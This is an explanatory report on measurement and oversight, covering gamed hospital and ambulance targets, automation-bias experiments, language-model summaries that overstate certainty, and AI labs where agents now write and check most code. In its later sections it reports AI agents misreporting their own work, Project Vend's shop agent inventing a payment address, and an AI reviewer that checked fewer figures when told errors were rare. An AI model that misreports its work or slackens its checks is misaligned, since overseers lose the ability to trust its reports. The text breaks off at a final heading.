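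Many of the practices involved daily measurement. Managers recorded defects by type, logged why machines had stopped, tracked yarn stocks and met each day to discuss the figures. If the daily records show that one loom produced half of yesterday's faults, a mechanic can repair it this morning, whereas a monthly total would show only that the plant wasted a lot of cloth.

But the consultants also introduced regular maintenance, tidier shop floors, clearer job descriptions and performance bonuses, so nobody can tell how much of the 17 per cent came from the daily indicators. The control plants had also received the diagnosis and supplied production data for the study, so both groups were doing some measurement. The trial therefore mainly tested whether help with using the figures and changing the work raised output. To isolate the effect of a dashboard, researchers would need one group of plants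 with the daily figures alone and another with the other changes alone.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that, about nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control group.

### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for the health service in England and gave each hospital and ambulance organization an annual rating from zero to three stars. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a low rating. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

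Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined how managers responded. Inspectors had found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times to under eight minutes. The corrections left a trace, as in this invented service with 1,000 calls:

| Response time | True number of calls | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | 550 | 550 |
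| 7 to 8 minutes | 150 | 220 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 120 | 50 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 90 | 90 |
| Over 10 minutes | 90 | 90 |

The service reached 70 per cent of calls in time but reported 77 per cent. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer. Here it drops from 220 to 50 and then rises to 90, which suggests that someone recorded about 70 late calls as on time.

A cluster of reported times just below a target is good evidence that people were responding to the target, but it does not by itself show that they lied. Dispatchers might have sent a second, closer vehicle to calls that were about to miss the target, or crews might have driven faster. Inspectors can check by comparing the reported times with the original call logs. The cluster also doesn't show which 70 records someone changed.

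Other organizations met their targets without changing any record. Hospital emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, where the time did not count, until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within four hours, but in a patient survey the figure was 77 per cent. The gap of 19 percentage points is too large to result only from patients' imprecise memory of waiting times.

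An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost sight over two years as a result. An auditor checking the waiting times of new patients would have found them correct.

The targets also did some good. England's ambulance services had been subject to the eight-minute target since 1996, but most improved sharply only after it began to affect their star ratings. *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports no comparable improvement in Wales, which had a response-time target but no star ratings. Altered records accounted for some of England's apparent gain, but probably not most of it.

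### CompStat in New York

CompStat began in 1994, when the New York police started mapping recent crimes in each precinct and calling precinct commanders to headquarters to explain them. Senior officers questioned the commanders in front of their colleagues and could reassign those who did badly. Unlike most interventors in Chile, these commanders could redeploy staff within days, for example by sending patrols to a street with a run of robberies.

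Murders in New York City fell from more than 1,900 in 1993 to fewer than 650 in 1998. In *The City That Became Safe*, Zimring (2012) compared police figures with independent records, including health department counts of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars. The police figures broadly matched the independent records, so the fall in crime was real.

It is unclear how much of the fall in New York's murders CompStat caused. Murders had already been falling since 1990, the city had hired thousands more officers, and violence was decreasing across the country. In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) compared New York with other large American cities, adjusting for differences in social conditions and policing. They found that New York's homicide trend under CompStat was not significantly different from the average. Because a comparison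 involving a single city has little statistical power, this result does not rule out an effect, but the raw fall in murders is not good evidence of one either.

Commanders also had reason to make crimes look less serious. Eterno and Silverman (2012), in *The Crime Numbers Game*, surveyed retired senior officers, and more than 100 said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. Stealing property worth more than $1,000 counted as grand larceny, one of the major crimes in the CompStat totals, while a smaller theft did not. To downgrade a theft, some officers looked online for a lower price for the stolen item so they could value it at $1,000 or less.

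A survey of this kind cannot show how many reports officers changed. They needed to downgrade only one report in 50 to turn a year with no change into a 2 per cent fall, but to produce a false fall of two-thirds they would have had to hide two of every three serious crimes, which they could hardly have done with murders. The long decline could therefore be genuine even if many of the small yearly improvements that commanders had to explain were not. In 2013 a committee appointed by the police commissioner also warned that audits of written reports would miss crimes that officers had never recorded.

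### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, described these problems in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to the relationship between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which changed once governments tried to base policy on it. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, and the English ambulance services are evidence against it, because their response times remained informative even though some were false.

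Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Before the four-hour target, a short wait was probably a sign that an emergency department was well staffed. Once hospitals could shorten the recorded wait by holding patients in ambulances, it became a less reliable sign of staffing.

In a 1976 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Altered ambulance times fit the first claim and the Bristol eye appointments fit the second. The distinction matters because an audit can catch a false number but does nothing about a true number that people achieved by neglecting something else. Soviet managers who held back output to keep next year's target low also reported true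 numbers.

### When measurement helps and when people game it

The temptation to cheat can be put in simple terms. Suppose an hour of honest work raises a manager's score by one point, while an hour of altering records raises it by three. Each point is worth a reward *w*. Auditors catch an alteration with probability *p*, cancel the points and impose a fine *F*. Altering the records pays if

3*w*(1 − *p*) − *pF* > *w*

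If auditors catch one alteration in ten, the fine must be at least 17 times the reward for a point to remove the incentive to cheat. That is $1,700 when a point is worth $100, and $17,000 if the government raises the reward to $1,000 to make managers try harder. If auditors catch at least two alterations in three, cheating gains the manager nothing even without a fine, however large the reward. Higher stakes therefore call for larger fines or better audits, but the English health service raised the stakes for ambulance managers before it had good checks on their data. Software that continuously scores individual workers, as in current algorithmic management, can attach such stakes to every task.

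The calculation changes if honest work has no effect on the score. A rural ambulance manager with too few vehicles may be unable to reach more patients in eight minutes. The right-hand side of the formula is then zero, and if there is no fine, he gains by cheating unless the auditors catch every case. The Indian plant managers, by contrast, could use their figures to find and repair faulty looms. They therefore had little reason to falsify the defect log, although bonuses tied to it could have given them one.

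Audits and local authority do not help if the indicator is too far from the goal. A murder count is close to what the police are trying to prevent, and killings are hard to reclassify. Waiting times for new eye patients are much further from the hospital's goal of saving people's sight. Adding a target for follow-up appointments would have protected the Bristol patients, but managers might then have neglected some other part of the service. A count of patients who lost their sight while waiting would have been closer to the goal, but as a target it would have come too late for those patients. Managers therefore usually need an early indicator to act on and a slower measure of the outcome to check it against.

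## Experiments on people who supervise automated reports

A dashboard with accurate figures can still fail if the person watching it misses an important reading. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, when British radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols missed echoes that were visible on their screens.

### Two founding experiments

In 1948 Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, published an experiment with a blank clock face. Its pointer moved one step a second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps. Observers watched alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes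 later research which found that detection also gets worse as the signal becomes rarer.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The idea came from aviation research. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that their instruments were always right and that the computer could be wrong. When the computer failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the computer responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

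Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to clinical work. A manager who relies on exception reports mainly risks omission errors, because most of the time the reports flag nothing.

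### Responding to alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact. Doctors override between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings, with a median of 87 per cent, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each warning as they receive more of them.

But overriding an alert can be the right decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. One large medical centre produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. A doctor who overrode 87 per cent would still have acted on six, which could include all four. The override rate alone does not show whether the doctor picked the right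 six. As with Cyberstride's alerts, most warnings are false when real faults are rare.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides more direct evidence of fatigue, from a study of British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, the wards with the most alerts may also have been the busiest, which could explain both results.

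Controlled experiments avoid that problem. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that put critical alarms first. The two groups made errors at similar rates in two scenarios with few alarms. In a third, where a failing cooling system set off a flood of alarms, the group with prioritized alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034). This is modest evidence that filtering helps when there are too many alarms to read, because the researchers made about 30 such comparisons between these groups, and one or two would reach that level by chance.

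People can miss rare targets even when they are not overloaded. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. Inattention was probably not the only reason, since answering "healthy" in doubtful cases reduces the total number of mistakes when nine cells in ten are healthy. It is still a bad policy when a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

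Adding more people did not help. Epping and colleagues tested majority votes of seven people, the same as the number of chairs in Cybersyn's operations room. If seven people each miss 30 per cent of the targets independently, a majority vote misses only 13 per cent, but if they each miss 51.1 per cent, the vote misses 52.4 per cent. The actual votes also did worse than individuals at 10 per cent prevalence.

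The researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the images to be labelled. For some workers, the researchers raised the share to 50 per cent among the practice images that came with correct answers. Those workers missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

### Checking an AI's recommendations

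*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The difference would be larger among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent did.

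An obvious remedy is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 American clinicians, who treated simulated patients with severe breathing problems. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of three diseases. One group saw all its estimates. The other saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever its estimate was wrong (and in a few places where it was right). The results for those estimates were:

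| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the estimate prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed in writing that a withheld estimate gave no information about the patient, yet many seem to have treated it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, but tiredness would not easily explain why only one kind of error returned to its old level. The result is a warning for any system built on exception reports, because it suggests that people read meaning into a missing report even after agreeing that it has none.

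The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

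Such results do not show that people would do better without the advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist rates 70 per cent of mammograms correctly alone (an invented figure). With suggestions that are wrong in a share *e* of cases, the expected score is

79.7 − 59.9*e*

The formula gives about 62 per cent at Dratsch's error rate of 30 per cent, so the advice does harm, and about 77 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent, so the advice helps. The advice makes no difference when about 16 per cent of suggestions are wrong. These figures hold only if people catch the same share of errors however rare errors become, which Epping and colleagues' results make doubtful.

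A trial in real clinics found less sign of automation bias. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received assessments written by a chatbot. A computer then tried to distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, and it did little better than chance, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. However, the trial did not plant errors in the assessments, and a doctor who accepts a correct assessment writes much the same note as one who reaches it alone.

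### Relying on AI summaries

A clinician who doubts a recommendation can look at the patient's chart again, but someone who reads a summary instead of the report has nothing to compare it with.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They counted three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a limit on who it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one study concluded that particular weekly doses of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

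Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with. The numbers for the summaries were much higher, and telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies usually made things worse:

| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

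The researchers also compared three of the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for a journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 67 per cent of the models' would, which is just over twice the share. The measure is strict, since a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts even where the evidence supports the general claim. But a manager who asks for a summary of a report wants its limits as well as its conclusions, and the experts kept the limits more often.

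*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed how certain it sounded in 37.5 to 64 per cent of cases. When asked to rewrite it as news, two of them did so in about 75 per cent. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. For example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a shadowless space on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

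The errors also built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. A report that an AI condenses for a department, then for a division and then for the board goes through a similar chain. The rates are rough, because another language model judged certainty, and even human judges often disagreed about it. The test also used small, cheap models, so the best current models may do better.

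*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole summaries of clinical trials. Annotators scored 51 of them from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, which covered the trials' numbers. The three models had broadly similar faults, so Claude's advantage in Peters and Chin-Yee's test may not extend to every kind of error.

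All three studies measured the summaries, not their effect on readers. To find out whether leaving out a qualification changes decisions, researchers would have to give some managers the full report and others the summary, then compare their decisions. Ackoff's exams on shortened articles came close to this in the 1960s, but they involved only 16 students.

### How many words can a manager check?

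In April 2026 Dan Davies, a former bank analyst who writes about management cybernetics, asked how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day before their attention fails. Many plans for AI in firms have language models write most documents and a knowledgeable person approve them, which saves money only if checking is much quicker than writing. Davies worried that checking is also much more tiring, just as supervising a self-driving car is more tiring than driving. He thought newspaper editing desks or bank compliance departments might know the answer, but doubted that firms would keep to any limit, because each would persuade itself that its own staff could exceed it.

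At 240 words a minute, a manager could read at most about 115,000 words in eight hours, without checking any of them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same one-page AI draft. One compares it with the source documents and corrects two wrong figures in 34 minutes, while the other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. If a page has 400 words, the first analyst could check about 5,600 words in eight hours and the second 32,000. The answer to Davies therefore varies almost sixfold depending on what counts as checking, even without allowing for fatigue.

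Lijo also works out how long a sensible person would spend on each draft. Suppose that finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts, q, is above a threshold:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time per draft is κ × ln(q ÷ q†). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85 per cent. If 10 per cent of drafts are faulty, the manager should spend about 12 minutes on each and can check 39 in eight hours. If 1 per cent are faulty, the best time is 50 seconds, and the manager can check 580 in eight hours. Under the model, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error in both cases, because the manager spends less time checking each draft when fewer are faulty.

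The model assumes κ stays at five minutes all day, whereas Davies was asking how quickly it rises. If κ doubled by the afternoon, the manager would need nearly 18 minutes for each draft from the worse batch, and checking the better batch would no longer be worthwhile.

None of these experiments supplies Davies's number. Mackworth measured how attention declines over time, but his subjects watched a pointer rather than reading prose. Epping and colleagues varied how rare the targets were, but their workers looked at pictures. The doctors in Pakistan checked written advice, but only six cases in 75 minutes. To answer Davies, an experiment would need people to read real documents with errors in known places, for whole days over weeks.

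A firm could test its own reviewers by planting known errors in AI output and recording whether they catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. The test would be slow, because a reviewer must catch 59 planted errors in a row before the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the reviewer misses fewer than one in 20. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should make the reviewer more alert, according to Epping and colleagues' results. The test would then overstate how well the reviewer does when real errors are rare.

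One of Davies's readers replied that machines are good at watching something that is usually fine and raising an alarm when it leaves its normal range. This holds where somebody can define the normal range, as with a boiler's pressure. There is no such range for a sentence that overstates the evidence for a new product, so the checker would have to be another AI. An AI reviewer does not get bored, but it may still stop checking if it is told that errors are rare. Lijo tested AI reviewers on short briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5 per cent of briefs went out with a wrong one.

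### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for the reader's reply comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every scan to find a cancer in fewer than ten women per thousand. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) cites earlier results in which screening with AI reduced reading work by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

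Those earlier results could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The 12 per cent difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the rate with AI was not higher by more than the margin its designers had set.

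Interval cancers supply the missing part of this fraction:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Given 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, those rates mean that screening found about 338 and 262 cancers respectively. Some of the extra 76 may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4 per cent. Still, saving so much work without missing more cancers is a real success, and the AI group had no more false alarms, since 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

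The trial could establish this because interval cancers are an independent check on screening. When a woman finds a lump, another doctor examines her and takes a biopsy, and the result does not depend on what the first radiologist wrote or how the AI scored the scan. The check is incomplete because a missed cancer that grows slowly may not appear within two years, but nobody in the screening programme can easily hide an interval cancer.

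Most management decisions have nothing like it. If an AI summary leaves out a doubt about a supplier and the manager signs the contract, a late delivery a year later could have many causes. If the manager turns the supplier down, nobody learns how that supplier would have performed. A firm also makes too few such decisions to divide them at random into two groups of 50,000. The person best placed to trace a failure to the summary is often the one who approved the summary.

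### What laboratory tasks leave out

Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by hurrying, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing their own kind of work, which included all four that found no bias. The doctors in Pakistan are a partial exception, though their patients were fictitious.

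Repetition works in the opposite direction, but nobody in these experiments supervised the same system for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Among 241 reviewers of code from the Copilot agent, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points over time, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. The agent's code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the paper treats habituation as the better explanation. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were short of time or thought the stakes were low, and some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention.

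These experiments almost entirely leave out careers and hierarchy. A student who spots a cancerous cell only has to press a key, while an employee who spots a mistake may have to tell a superior who has already announced the result. In several of the historical cases, somebody noticed the problem and the failure came afterward, but nearly all of these experiments end at detection. McChristian had better figures for enemy strength in 1967, and an analyst saw in 2019 that the site at Minab had changed.

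The experiments also placed errors without regard to where the checker would look. A manager who checks one figure in five will catch about a fifth of the errors if they are scattered at random, but none if whoever writes the report knows which figures the manager always checks and hides bad results in the others. Most people who report to management have a stake in how their reports are read, and AI agents also sometimes report inaccurately on their own work. Choosing the figures to check at random each time restores the one-in-five chance, but only for errors in figures that the report includes.

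## Surveys and company reports on organizations run through algorithms and AI agents

Algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates people's work, is now common in large economies. Organizations where AI agents do most of the work under human supervision are much rarer. The best-documented examples are the companies that make the agents, and they supply most of the evidence about themselves.

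### Software that manages people

The broadest survey of employers comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), it asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 tools, from automatic shift schedules to performance leaderboards. A later summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind:

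| Purpose of the tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The totals are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include software that collects data about workers without processing it. A firm may count as an adopter just for using an electronic time clock. Tools with direct consequences for workers were less common. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of managers said their firms used software to reward good work, and 14 per cent said their firms used it to punish poor work. American firms used the most tools, with more than three-quarters of managers reporting at least ten of the 15.

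Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28 per cent), software logic they could not follow (27 per cent) and poor protection of workers' health (27 per cent).

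The OECD survey recorded managers' opinions of the decisions and did not measure the decisions themselves. Many American managers believed the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase. Managers can be wrong about their own systems. In the 1960s, Ackoff met some who wanted a bigger version of a stock program that was losing money. Nearly 90 per cent of the managers surveyed said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or consultation with workers, but the OECD says more research is needed on whether these work.

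Workers report less of this software than managers do. In a 2025 survey for the European Commission's research centre, González Vázquez and colleagues found that over a third of EU workers had their working hours tracked digitally. The worker and manager surveys can both be right, because a manager answers for a whole firm. If a company tracks only 50 drivers out of 1,000 employees, its manager reports monitoring even though 950 of its workers would report none.

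Some workers may not know about algorithmic management at their workplace. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a survey of about 1,400 European workers, under the headline that one in three were left in the dark. UNI Europa is a trade union federation, and workers who answer a union's survey about software may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

### Pay, pace and appeal

Surveys are a poor way to measure how such software affects pay, since workers seldom know what they would have earned without it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) instead uses records of 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Afterwards the drivers earned less, waited longer for jobs and had less predictable work, while Uber kept a larger share of the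 fares.

The study had no comparison group of drivers without dynamic pricing, and the drivers had chosen to take part. A shortage of passengers could explain some of the longer waits, but it would less easily explain why Uber's share of each fare rose.

The best-known evidence on the pace of work comes from Amazon's warehouses. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for the company described software that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the software, but this helps a worker slowed by a broken conveyor only if the supervisor has time to learn the cause and is not afraid to overrule the system.

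In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected suspected fraud. The court found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic, so the drivers had rights under European data protection law against automated decisions. Uber's managers could still have truthfully told a survey that a person reviewed each dismissal.

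### How AI laboratories delegate work

According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much code themselves as in 2024, they would account for about 2 per cent of the total, so Claude's share may be well above 90 per cent.

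Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, but they cannot review it as they used to. An engineer who spent half an hour a day checking code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to check 45 times as much code at the same speed.

Much of the checking has therefore moved to AI too. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly use them to write the tests and check the code. According to a second-hand summary, *Codex Subagents & Claude 1M Context Fix Agent Workflows*, Anthropic's AI reviewers raised the share of code changes that got a substantive review from 16 to 54 per cent, with under 1 per cent false positives. The false-positive rate does not measure how many faults the reviewers miss.

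Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. This figure measures how often a person had to be involved, rather than who wrote the code, as Anthropic's does. The two companies may therefore work in much the same way despite their very different figures, since an engineer can steer Claude while it writes code. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, so a large share of AI-written code does not by itself show that research has become faster.

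OpenAI has published the most detail. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents ran, not what they discovered. The ratio still helps show how little supervision agents now get. Researchers who did nothing but watch their agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work (60 ÷ 3.1). The median researcher's daily use was worth about $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If running time grew in proportion to the value of that use, the 19 minutes has fallen to less than five, though part of the increase came from more expensive models.

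OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents finished research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

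OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. For example, if agents always complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5 to 43 per cent would raise the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent. However, OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work over time, which would hide some of the improvement. To separate the two effects, the company would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

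In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include many of those a supervisor would find hardest to check. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Outside the laboratories, AI already has some influence on what people choose to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and found that they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of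 requests. They may have checked more of the output outside the chat, which the study could not observe.

### An agent in charge of a shop

In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could run a small business. In Project Vend, the model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers for a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Claude sometimes gave customers an invented payment address, so their money never arrived. When staff began asking for tungsten cubes, it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

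The shop lost money. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as chief executive, in which the business mostly stopped making losses. The chief executive agent approved the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper, so it probably had the same weakness. Making the shopkeeper follow a procedure, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, seems to have helped more than adding the chief executive.

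The same month, Wall Street Journal journalists described a similar machine in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers would not try to trick the machine as the journalists did, but a business has to be able to withstand the few who would.

These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the trials reveal little about how well a current one would run a shop. They do show that the mistakes were visible because a shop has a bank balance, which does not depend on the agent's account of how business is going.

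### Whether agents report their work accurately

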